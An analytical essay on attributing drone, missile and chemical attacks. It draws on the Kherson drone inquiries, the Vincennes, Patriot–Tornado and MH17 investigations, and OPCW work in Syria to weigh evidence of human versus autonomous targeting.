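Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling in Antonivka on 28 September 2024 when she saw a drone take off from a roof. It followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a grenade that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. A Telegram channel posted a three-second clip, filmed by hand from a computer screen, and called her a soldier in the caption. A longer clip from the same drone, posted on 9 October, shows it tracking her for at least 13 seconds as she swerves. Researchers matched the two clips, and Pavlenko confirmed that both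 showed the attack on her.

Human Rights Watch's full report dates the first clip to the day of the attack, but its news release, Human Rights Watch (2025), dates it to the day after. A saved copy of the post would show which date is right. The commission also describes a 23-year-old cyclist wounded in Antonivka that month. He is very probably Pavlenko, so the two bodies' cases overlap and can't simply be added together.

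The commission found that in some attacks on cars, operators waited to drop the explosive until the car had stopped and the passengers had opened the doors. It judged that this probably made the blast more lethal. The timing suggests that someone was watching the people in the car and deciding when to strike.

The channels also posted maps of a "red zone" of about 45 square kilometres and warned that drone teams would destroy any vehicle there. In one post in July 2024, they told civilians that "any movement is a target". The commission treated these threats, together with the footage, as evidence that the attackers intended to kill civilians and spread terror. The posts are less helpful than the footage for determining whether a human chose the target, because a commander could order a pilot to attack any vehicle in the area or program an autonomous weapon to do so.

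It also matters who wrote the posts. Human Rights Watch could not confirm who ran the channels. The commission thought they belonged to the attacking units or people close to them, because the videos could only have come from the drones' original feeds. That is a good reason to connect a channel with a unit, but the person who wrote a caption may not have flown the drone.

In May 2025 the commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It also found that they had committed murder as a crime against humanity, meaning that the killings were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It found that publishing the videos was also a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. In October it added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. Human Rights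 Watch documented at least 45 apparently deliberate strikes on civilians and civilian objects, and it also found war crimes and "apparent crimes against humanity".

By October the commission had also identified individual operators, their units and their commanders, up to Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. This provides much of what is needed for the last of the six findings, which is who launched the weapon and with what instructions. The inquiries into Libya and Zaporizhzhia left that question open.

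In 2026 the commission worked mostly on other subjects. According to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), the commission concluded in October that Russia had deliberately attacked the power and heating systems in waves of hundreds of drones and missiles. It relied on the accounts of 255 people who had lived through the winter, evidence from Ukrainian authorities and others, and Russian officials' declarations about a plan. This conclusion is about the people who ordered the attacks, so it would hold regardless of how each drone found its target.

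### Which signs point to an operator?

Much of what looks like human behaviour in drone footage could also come from software. Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically once the user has marked them on the screen. A long chase may therefore show only that a person, or recognition software if the drone carried it, picked the target at the start.

| In the footage | Why it suggests a person | How software could produce it |
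|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of one cyclist or car | Somebody kept the drone on the same target | Tracking software can do this, whoever picked the target |
| Hovering before the attack | Somebody was deciding | The software may have been unsure of a match or waiting for permission |
| Repeated passes | Somebody saw that the first attempt had failed | A program can make the drone circle and try again |
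| Waiting for car doors to open | Somebody expected passengers to get out | Software set to attack people would also wait until it detected one |
| A cursor marking a target, after which the drone turns | Somebody used the controls | Very unlikely in flight, though an editor could add a cursor later |
| A spoken order, after which the drone obeys | Somebody directed the attack | As above: an editor could add the sound |

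The best video evidence is an on-screen command followed by the drone's response. Boxes around people or vehicles are ambiguous, because software can draw them whether or not a human chooses the target. Most published descriptions of the Kherson videos cover what the drone did and what its camera showed, rather than commands on the screen. The case that humans chose the targets therefore depends partly on what kind of drones they were.

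Human Rights Watch identified drone models by comparing the on-screen map, typeface and text with examples from the manufacturers. Many were quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI, modified to drop explosives. An ordinary camera drone may follow a cyclist by itself, but it would not normally release a grenade unless a person triggered the release or had added software to do so. Neither inquiry reports any sign of such software. Operators have been identified, and the people running the channels boasted about their "hunters", so human selection is by far the best explanation.

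Some attacks on houses also required much improvisation. In many of those the commission investigated in 2025, one drone broke a hole in the roof and a second dropped an explosive through it to start a fire, while others hovered nearby to keep people from putting it out. A team of pilots talking to one another is much more likely to have coordinated this than a program, though a program could in principle do it.

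The same reasoning is riskier for other drones. The commission wrote that the models it documented, including the Molniya, let an operator watch and select targets in real time. That was a reasonable description in 2025, but by July 2026 Russia was also flying the version without a control antenna.

Video that ends just before impact is also weaker evidence of human control than it seems. The commission noted that such video is typical of drones that explode on impact. The explosion destroys the camera, so somebody must have received the pictures almost to the end, but a drone can send pictures without taking orders. A quadcopter that drops its bomb and flies home may not even have sent live video, because the crew could have copied the recording from its memory card.

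Witnesses on the ground can provide less evidence than video about whether a human chose the target. Tetiana Kravchuk, a lawyer from Antonivka, hid among trees and heard a drone circling closer until it was four metres above her. Her account is good evidence that the drone pursued her, but she could not have known who or what was steering it. Witnesses are more useful for checking whether there were soldiers nearby, how long the drone stayed and when it struck.

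### When there is no video

Most attacks never appear online, so even when a unit that usually posts its attacks publishes nothing about one of them, that is weak evidence that the drone had no pilot. In August 2024 the governor of Kherson region reported about 3,300 Russian drone attacks in thirty days. The commission examined far fewer videos, a little over 300 from about ten months, though it was not trying to collect every one.

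Suppose that a unit carried out 100 attacks, 90 piloted and 10 autonomous, and posted video of a fifth of the piloted ones and none of the others. Of the 82 attacks without a published video, 10 would be autonomous, so the lack of a video would raise the chance that an attack was autonomous from 10 to only about 12 per cent.

Video may be missing for many ordinary reasons, even if a human chose the target. Jamming may have cut off the picture, the drone may have missed, the crew may have had no success worth publicizing, or the unit may be keeping footage of a new weapon secret. A published video does not rule out autonomy either, because an autonomous drone may still transmit footage to its crew.

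Investigators can establish less when they cannot enter the area. The commission tried to investigate Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but Russia did not let it in or answer its questions. The residents it could interview had left the area and had not seen such attacks themselves. The commission reached no conclusion, but this does not clear Ukraine of the allegations.

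### Selected, edited and fabricated footage

The people running the Kherson channels chose which clips to publish. One of the largest channels, "From Mariupol to the Carpathians", raised money to buy drones for Russian units, so those running it had a reason to show successful strikes. The commission describes clips styled like video games, often with music. Because the clips were selected, they can't show what share of drone attacks hit civilians, or how often an operator recognised a civilian and turned away, but a single clear clip can still prove what happened in one attack.

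Editing can also remove the moments when the target was chosen. A clip that starts with the drone already chasing a car does not show how a person or machine picked that car. Human Rights Watch analysed 42 additional videos of attacks on vehicles, and in most of them it could not tell whether civilians or soldiers were using the vehicle. It left two attacks out of its count because the targets might have been soldiers. One video shows a man taking an assault rifle from his car and aiming it at the drone, and the other shows a man wearing body armour in the colour that Ukrainian forces use.

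Fabrication is a growing problem for all this work. The *Berkeley Protocol* warns that online footage may be "compromised or misattributed", and the cover of its 2020 version is a satellite image generated by artificial intelligence. A reverse image search will not catch a newly fabricated video. Investigators have a better chance of catching one if they look for things a forger can't easily control, such as a crater in the right place, hospital records, or a second recording from another angle. The commission found people who appeared in the videos, interviewed them and collected medical reports and death certificates.

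In a subtler forgery, someone could add a cursor and a voice giving orders to genuine footage of an autonomous attack, or remove them from footage of a piloted one. The street, the shadows and the victim would all be real, so the video would pass the usual checks. To detect the change, an investigator would need the original recording, or a command log from the drone or its controller.

### People who knew the settings

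Members of the launching crew may know things that no video shows. For example, a deserter who prepared drones for flight could say whether crews set the software to wait for confirmation and which kinds of target they loaded. Intercepted radio traffic might include an operator describing a target just before the strike. A leaked order might permit attacks on anything that moved in a given area, while a leaked manual would show only which modes were available.

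Deserters have already given investigators evidence about orders. *Russia 'committed crimes against humanity' in Ukraine*, a news report on an earlier inquiry by the commission, quotes its finding that, according to deserters from the Russian army, "there is a policy not to take prisoners". They described orders given to people, not weapon settings, but investigators could ask similar witnesses how their units set up drones.

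Investigators can test such accounts by comparing them with one another and with other evidence, as the commission's later interviews show. In March 2026 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2026) reported on 85 deserters, 61 of whom had experienced, seen or known of commanders' brutality towards their own soldiers. Their descriptions were strikingly similar, and 82 public documents showed the same pattern. If several soldiers who had never met described the same drone setting, that would be much stronger evidence than one soldier's account, especially if a recovered drone of the same type had that setting.

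Prisoners' statements need particular care. In the same report, the commission found that Russian investigators had used torture to extract confessions and record false statements, which they presented in court and gave to the media. Either side could use similar treatment to get a filmed confession from a captured drone operator. A prisoner who speaks freely also has reasons to lie. An operator suspected of killing civilians might claim that the software chose the targets, and only the operator's own side may have the records to disprove it.

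For a leaked document, investigators need to know who wrote it, who received it and how it reached them. The International Criminal Court asks for much of this information to accompany digital evidence, including the source, original author and chronological chain of custody, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. Investigators need the same information about an intercept supplied by one of the warring armies. They should also ask for the whole recording, since an extract may leave out an order or a correction.

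Russian forces may already hold some of the most useful records. In July 2025 Teplinsky briefed Russia's defence minister on a system that let his forces use drones under a single plan and "keep track of their usage". How much detail the system stores isn't public. If it records the crew, time and mode of each flight, investigators with a leaked copy could look up attacks whose place and time they have already established from video.

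## What have inquiries with fuller evidence shown about human decisions?

Investigators of drone attacks have seldom seen the records of the unit that launched the drone, but they have had much better access for some older weapons. After American crews mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a British jet in 2003, official inquiries obtained evidence from the side that fired. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, investigators gathered a great deal of evidence about the launcher's journey but almost none about what the crew did inside. People fired the missiles in all three cases, but what they knew and how carefully they had considered the shot were much harder to establish.

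### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down with two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew, had recorded its data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia under a documented chain of custody, and analysts there recovered almost all the data. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the recordings with the crew's testimony. The two often agreed but conflicted on several points that had helped persuade the captain to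 fire.

| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at missile launch | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a code of the type airliners use |
| Path | Veering into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre line |

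Fogarty's team could explain some of these errors. The operator who reported the F-14 code had to move the receiver's listening area by hand to follow the aircraft, but left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then one operator began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude, so he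 relied on others for that information.

One supervisor remembered seeing 7,800 feet when the airliner was six miles away. The tapes show that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it was falling. The supervisor remembered a real altitude but placed it at the wrong time. An investigator who questions a drone crew should expect similar mistakes from honest witnesses and check their accounts against a log where possible.

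Fogarty had no doubt that Rogers made the decision. Rogers ordered the attack and turned the firing key, believing that an F-14 was about to attack his ship. He had earlier said he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off, partly because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals expected of a fighter. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

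It is less clear why Rogers finally fired. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the same evidence and thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. The tapes could not resolve the disagreement or even show what Rogers had done at his own console.

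Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and partly because he thought an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was an Iranian pilgrimage flight. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not heading towards it, so its crew had an easier decision. Still, their judgments show that people could assess the available information without concluding that the aircraft was a fighter.

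Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the Aegis combat system. People made that information less accurate as they passed it on. But Aegis could not have identified the aircraft as an airliner, because it was not designed to recognise types of aircraft.

Fogarty was not independent, because he worked for Central Command, which was responsible for American operations in the Gulf. His factual findings are still credible because they embarrassed his superiors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's conclusions that nobody had been negligent and that Iran shared the blame deserve more caution, because he was judging his own side.

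### One minute at a Patriot battery

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and classify what it detects. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the system's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

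The Patriot's computer classified threats by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado began to meet these criteria when it started its descent. The British board of inquiry thought much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been appropriate.

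The board listed eight contributory factors. One was a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Five concerned the Patriot battery and its rules, codes or training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

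The board's list includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation", a phrase that could mislead someone searching the records for evidence of an autonomous weapon. It means the crew had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio, so it had poor information about the friendly aircraft nearby.

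The US military's separate inquiry emphasised a different cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed on both points but also criticised the procedures. A finding that a crew followed its procedures therefore does not show that it had a good chance of recognising a mistake.

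The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, but found that its operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

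With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can be dangerous. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms over the campaign, almost as many as the nine real missiles. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to question an alarm, even though the software would have been right about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights.

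The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Its full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions about automation.

The Tornado's destruction was not an autonomous engagement under the definition used for drones, because the crew could have declined to fire after the software singled out the aircraft and wrongly labelled it a missile. It is less clear how much judgement they exercised, since they had only that label, no identification signal, little contact with other units and training that encouraged them to trust the computer.

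### Approval without judgement

The clearest example of approval without an independent check comes from the Vincennes. Before firing, Rogers asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded American naval forces in the Gulf from another ship, to approve the attack. Less agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. Although the record shows that Less gave his approval, he could not tell whether the aircraft was a fighter because he had no usable live data from the Vincennes and no time to verify the identification.

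A drone's log could have the same problem. The operator's confirmation in the invented Log B does not show whether the operator studied the picture, noticed a red cross on the truck's side or pressed the button out of habit.

To assess the operator's judgement, an investigator would need other records:

- the picture and labels on the operator's screen, at the quality the operator saw
- the time available before the chance to attack passed
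- any warnings or doubts that other people raised
- the operator's training and orders, especially on when to reject the software's suggestions
- the operator's earlier approvals and refusals

The last of these can be revealing if investigators also know how often the software was wrong. Suppose the software proposed 100 targets, ten of them mistaken, and the operator approved all 100. An operator with an even chance of noticing each mistake would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so the record would be strong evidence that the operator was checking very little. If all 100 suggestions had been correct, approving them all would be consistent with careful checking.

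An operator who had watched a tank for ten minutes might need only a second to confirm it, so a quick approval can still be careful. Longer deliberation can also lead to a bad decision. Rogers weighed several pieces of evidence and still shot down an airliner. An investigator should therefore report separately whether a person approved the attack, what that person could have known, and whether there is evidence that they used that knowledge.

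### Tracing the missile that hit flight 17

Flight 17 crashed on 17 July 2014 in an area where Ukraine was fighting separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). All 298 people on board died. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) summarises how Dutch judges concluded that a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had hit the plane. The missile came from a TELAR, a tracked vehicle that carries missiles and its own radar.

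The judges identified the missile from fragments in victims' bodies and pieces stuck in the wreckage. These pieces, unlike loose metal on the ground in a war zone, could not have come from another weapon. One fragment from a crew member's body had part of a bow-tie shape that occurs only in a newer type of Buk warhead. The defence objected that it weighed 5.7 grams, while a complete bow-tie piece weighs 8.1. But investigators had detonated a warhead in a test, and some pieces weighed as little as 2.5 grams afterwards. A green lump in a cockpit window groove and a strip of metal in the frame also matched parts of a Buk missile.

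Photographs helped locate the launch site. Someone in the town of Torez photographed a smoke trail from a balcony at 16:25, and someone in nearby Snizhne photographed one at about the same time. Dutch forensic examiners examined the Torez photographer's camera and memory card and found no sign of tampering. Each photograph gave only a direction, but the two directions crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images taken before and after the crash showed a new dark patch in a field there, with vehicle tracks more than three metres wide leading to it.

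A DPR fighter, whom the court called M58, was beside that field. He said he heard a tracked vehicle, saw a missile rise and then saw a Buk TELAR with one missile missing. The judges gave little weight to his inconsistent details about times and distances, but they believed his account of the launch because such an event makes a stronger impression and other evidence supported him.

Investigators reconstructed the launcher's route from intercepted calls, phone-mast records and images people took along the road. In calls that morning, separatists discussed a Buk that was on its way and had to go to "Pervomaiske". The images showed the launcher travelling through several towns on a trailer pulled by a Volvo truck with a white cab, and the phones of the men escorting it moved along the same route. A video from Makiivka showed the launcher with four missiles, and another from Luhansk early the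 next morning showed it with one missing.

The Buk's manufacturer, the Russian state-owned company Almaz-Antey, argued that the missile had come from a different place. The court rejected its analysis because other experts could not reproduce the calculations, not just because the company had an interest in the outcome. Checking whether other experts can reproduce the results would also be a useful test of a drone maker's claims about its software.

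### Convictions without the crew

Even with all this evidence, the court could not establish what the crew did during the launch, who ordered it or why. It still convicted three men, Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko, who had not been in the launcher.

The judges first had to decide whether the launch was deliberate. They reasoned that a Buk requires a highly trained crew, who must prepare the system, identify and check a target and then decide to fire. Nobody goes through these steps by accident, so someone must have intended to shoot down an aircraft. The court also inferred that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military plane. This is supported by the testimony of a witness, M58, who described joy around him when the missile hit, and then horror when people realised what it had hit.

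That mistake did not help the accused. Soldiers in an international armed conflict may have immunity for attacking an enemy aircraft, but the court held that these men did not belong to Russia's armed forces and had no right to shoot down any aircraft. The prosecution therefore did not need to prove exactly what the crew believed.

The court then examined each man's role. Dubinskiy arranged the launcher's delivery and directed its transport. Kharchenko escorted it to the field and organised its protection there. No evidence showed that Girkin, the DPR's military commander, knew about this launcher before it fired. The judges still convicted him, because he had the authority to decide whether such weapons were used, accepted their use and helped send the launcher back to Russia afterwards. They acquitted a fourth man, Pulatov. He had met Kharchenko and seen the launcher on its way to the field,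 but the court could not establish what the two men said, and Kharchenko already had his orders from Dubinskiy.

Much of this evidence has an equivalent in a drone case, since people also buy, transport and launch drones. The inference about the crew is harder to apply to drones. Because a Buk's crew has to work through a targeting procedure, the court could conclude, without knowing who the crew were, that they had chosen an aircraft to attack. Launching a drone that can select its own target is also deliberate, but the launch alone does not show that anyone chose the person or object it hit.

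### The rulings on Russia in 2025

Two international bodies later held Russia itself responsible. One was the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, which voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken international air law, in a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands. ICAO (2025) said this was the first time the council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. According to the UK Government's *MH17* (2025), a clear majority found that Russia had breached Article 3bis of the Chicago Convention, which concerns the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

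On 9 July, the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for the deaths of everyone on board. According to Dhaka Stream, the court said it did not need to decide "exactly who had fired the missile", because Russia was responsible for both its own forces and the separatists. Like the Dutch judges, the court thought that whoever fired had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

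The European court based part of its ruling on Dutch evidence that a Buk launcher (TELAR) acting alone could not distinguish a civilian aircraft from a military one. It also found that Russia had done nothing to ensure accurate identification. The court therefore did not need to know what happened in the crew's last minute to find fault with how Russia had allowed the weapon to be used. After an attack by an autonomous drone, investigators could similarly ask what its sensors could distinguish and what the people who sent it did about the limits.

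The evidence about flight 17 is in many ways richer than the evidence about the Tornado, but much less is known about the decision to fire. The main difference is cooperation. In the Tornado case, the US Army shared information openly, including statements from American witnesses, and the British board wrote that it could not otherwise have formed such an accurate picture. The Russian authorities repeatedly put forward material blaming Ukraine, and the District Court of The Hague noted that this material had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) reports that the European court also held Russia responsible for adding to relatives' suffering by denying involvement and obstructing the investigations.

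A court can respond to such obstruction by drawing inferences from it. According to the headnote to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which also covers other violations in Ukraine, the judges drew inferences from the limited access that independent monitors had. But an inference against a government does not give investigators a crew's conversation or the image on its screen. Investigators learned most about a crew's decision in two cases, one in which the United States was investigating its own ship and another in which it was helping a close ally. Ukrainian investigators who want the mission records of a Russian drone unit would have to get them from an enemy.

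## Could an inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons do better?

An international inspectorate with a legal right of entry could demand records that an army would never give its enemy. The closest model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has monitored compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Without visiting the sites, investigators working with the OPCW have established who carried out several attacks in Syria, partly by matching impurities in a nerve agent to samples from the Syrian government's stock. An inspectorate for autonomous weapons could handle evidence the same way, but it would have no evidence as strong as the chemical match, and an uncooperative government could withhold far more from it.

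### Rights of entry

Any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has no right to keep the inspectors out. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No UN sanctions panel has such a strong right of access, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A state that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

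The convention also provides for investigations of alleged use. At a member's request, the OPCW's Director-General sends a team to take samples and interview victims. The team must report anything that might help identify where the weapon came from.

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987, covers states outside the convention. Any UN member can report a chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts without asking the Security Council. Syria had not yet joined the convention when sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. UN experts who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations reached the area within days. They found sarin and the remains of rockets, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

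### From what happened to who did it

Syria joined the convention that autumn. The OPCW then oversaw the removal and destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, about 1,300 tons according to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. Allegations of new attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The mission had no mandate to assign blame (VOA, 2018).

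In 2015 the Security Council gave the job of assigning blame to a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which named those responsible for six attacks. A table by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, lists four by the Syrian government and two by a non-state actor, the Islamic State group. For one of the Islamic State attacks, in the village of Umm Hawsh, the Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) relied mainly on geography. The mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres, only two forces were that close, and the shells came from the side that Islamic State held.

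Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the joint mechanism in October and November 2017, and the mechanism closed. The following June, the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. Rappler notes that Syria and Russia objected. The new Investigation and Identification Team took over the joint mechanism's work "under the sole authority of the OPCW", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*.

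| Body | Created by | Question | Could a veto end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | UN General Assembly, 1987 | Did anyone use a chemical or biological weapon? | No |
| Fact-Finding Mission | OPCW, 2014 | Did anyone use a chemical weapon in Syria? | No |
| Joint mechanism | Security Council, 2015 | Who used it? | Yes, and one did |
| Identification team | OPCW members' vote, 2018 | Who used it? | No |

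The identification team published its first findings in OPCW (2020). The team names an attacker only if it has "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for an "ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. A conviction requires much stronger evidence. The team establishes facts, but it cannot convict anyone, rule that a state has broken the convention, or compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

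Syria would not recognise the team and refused its coordinator a visa, although a Security Council resolution required it to give the OPCW "immediate and unfettered access". The team chose not to treat this refusal as evidence of guilt, which made its findings harder to dismiss because none of them depends on it. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, did draw inferences from limited access in the flight 17 case.

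The team also had to be selective. It started with 39 incidents, set aside the six that the joint mechanism had dealt with, chose nine of the rest and began with three. An inspectorate for drones would need to be far more selective, because Russian drones have attacked the Kherson region alone thousands of times in a month.

### Matching sarin to a stockpile

The joint mechanism's most detailed chemical work concerned Khan Shaykhun, a town held by armed opposition groups in north-western Syria. On 4 April 2017 about 100 people died there and at least 200 more fell ill. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in OPCW (2017) that the cause was sarin or a sarin-like substance. The joint mechanism then had to find out who had released it.

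The sarin was binary, meaning someone had made it by combining ingredients shortly before use. The main ingredient was methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, and the others were an ordinary alcohol and a compound called hexamine. Any chemical process leaves small amounts of by-products, which carry over into whatever someone makes next. They can reveal how a chemical was produced and sometimes which batch of ingredients it came from.

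The OPCW had a batch to compare because it kept samples of the DF when it removed Syria's stockpile in 2014. A laboratory examined five of them and found an impurity called phosphorus hexafluoride (PF6) in all of them. Samples of soil and debris from Khan Shaykhun also contained PF6.

This match would mean little if all DF contained PF6, so the laboratory tested how PF6 forms. It appeared when chemists made DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas, but not when they used another common ingredient. PF6 did not form during long storage and remained after distillation. Two of the five stockpile samples contained a second impurity, phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with that impurity, two further groups of by-products formed, and both were in the samples from the town.

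The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism concluded that the DF used to make the sarin had very likely come from Syria's stockpile. It stressed that this finding concerned only where the DF came from, not who had released the sarin. The best alternative explanation was that someone had stolen the DF, but the Syrian government undermined it by repeatedly insisting that its stockpile had always been under its full control.

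Investigators therefore had to establish separately how the sarin arrived. It had come from a crater about 1.5 metres wide in a paved road. A large piece of metal lay deep inside the crater, and a metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. Experts thought this evidence fitted a heavy bomb with a liquid filling and a small explosive charge, falling at high speed. Syria argued that someone had set off a container of sarin on the ground with up to 10 kilograms of explosive, but the experts said such an explosion would have done much more damage nearby.

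The evidence about the aircraft was weaker. Syria let the investigators visit the Shayrat airbase, read copies of its logbooks and interview a pilot, who said he had flown no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. An expert calculated that a bomb released from that distance could have hit the town, depending on the aircraft's height and speed. The joint mechanism found no specific information confirming that a Syrian jet from Shayrat had attacked the town that morning. It still held Syria responsible, because the chemistry, the crater, the number of victims and the presence of a Syrian aircraft nearby all supported that conclusion.

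Hospital records list 57 patients as admitted before the attack, and ten more as admitted at 7:00 to a hospital 125 kilometres away, which they could not have reached by then. The joint mechanism acknowledged that these discrepancies might reflect either staging or poor record-keeping, but it did not investigate them and decided that they did not affect its conclusion. It should have investigated them, if only because critics were bound to. Still, overwhelmed hospitals often write down the wrong time, and record-keeping errors could not explain the impurities in the crater.

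### Evidence that others collected

The identification team's first three cases were attacks on Ltamenah, a town about 15 kilometres from Khan Shaykhun, in the two weeks before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The team concluded that Syrian jets had dropped sarin bombs in Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the hospital there on 25 March.

The Fact-Finding Mission wrote in OPCW (2017), its report on the 30 March attack, that "complete, direct, and immediate access" gives investigators the best chance of finding evidence. Its investigators had no such access in Ltamenah, where local people collected the samples. One bomb fragment reached the OPCW almost eleven months after the attack. To reconstruct its chain of custody, the identification team used videos whose location a specialist institute had confirmed, and interviewed people about how they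 had collected and stored the fragment. The team set aside another fragment from the same crater, partly because it could not fully trace who had held it.

The best protection against tampering was that some of the chemical evidence was sealed inside parts of the bomb. Two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle survived the attack of 30 March, and specialists had considerable difficulty opening them. The interiors contained chemicals characteristic of Syrian sarin. To fake this evidence, someone would have had to get the right chemicals into the sealed parts without leaving a trace.

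When a sample arrives, the OPCW's laboratory checks the seals, divides the sample and sends portions to two designated laboratories, which are independent and approved by the OPCW. It also sends them control samples, some with a relevant chemical and some without, to check whether either laboratory misses a substance or reports one that is not there.

Custody also matters less if evidence from opposing sides agrees. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the rebels and the government both supplied samples, and these matched. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reports that the match helped dispel doubts about tampering and that all sides endorsed the finding that sarin had been used, although they disagreed about who used it.

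The hospital attack was much harder to solve by chemistry. Chlorine is a common industrial product, and no single substance proves that someone released it as a gas or shows where it came from. Soil near the cylinder contained more chloride than soil farther away, but the OPCW team could not trace the chlorine to a source. From the patients' records alone, a medical expert could not say with high confidence that chlorine had caused their symptoms. The team identified the attacker mainly from the helicopter. Spotters had reported two helicopters leaving a government airbase shortly before the attack, witnesses saw one drop the cylinder, and none of the government's opponents had aircraft in the area.

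For all three attacks, the team could name the air force but not the people who gave the orders.

### The dispute over Douma

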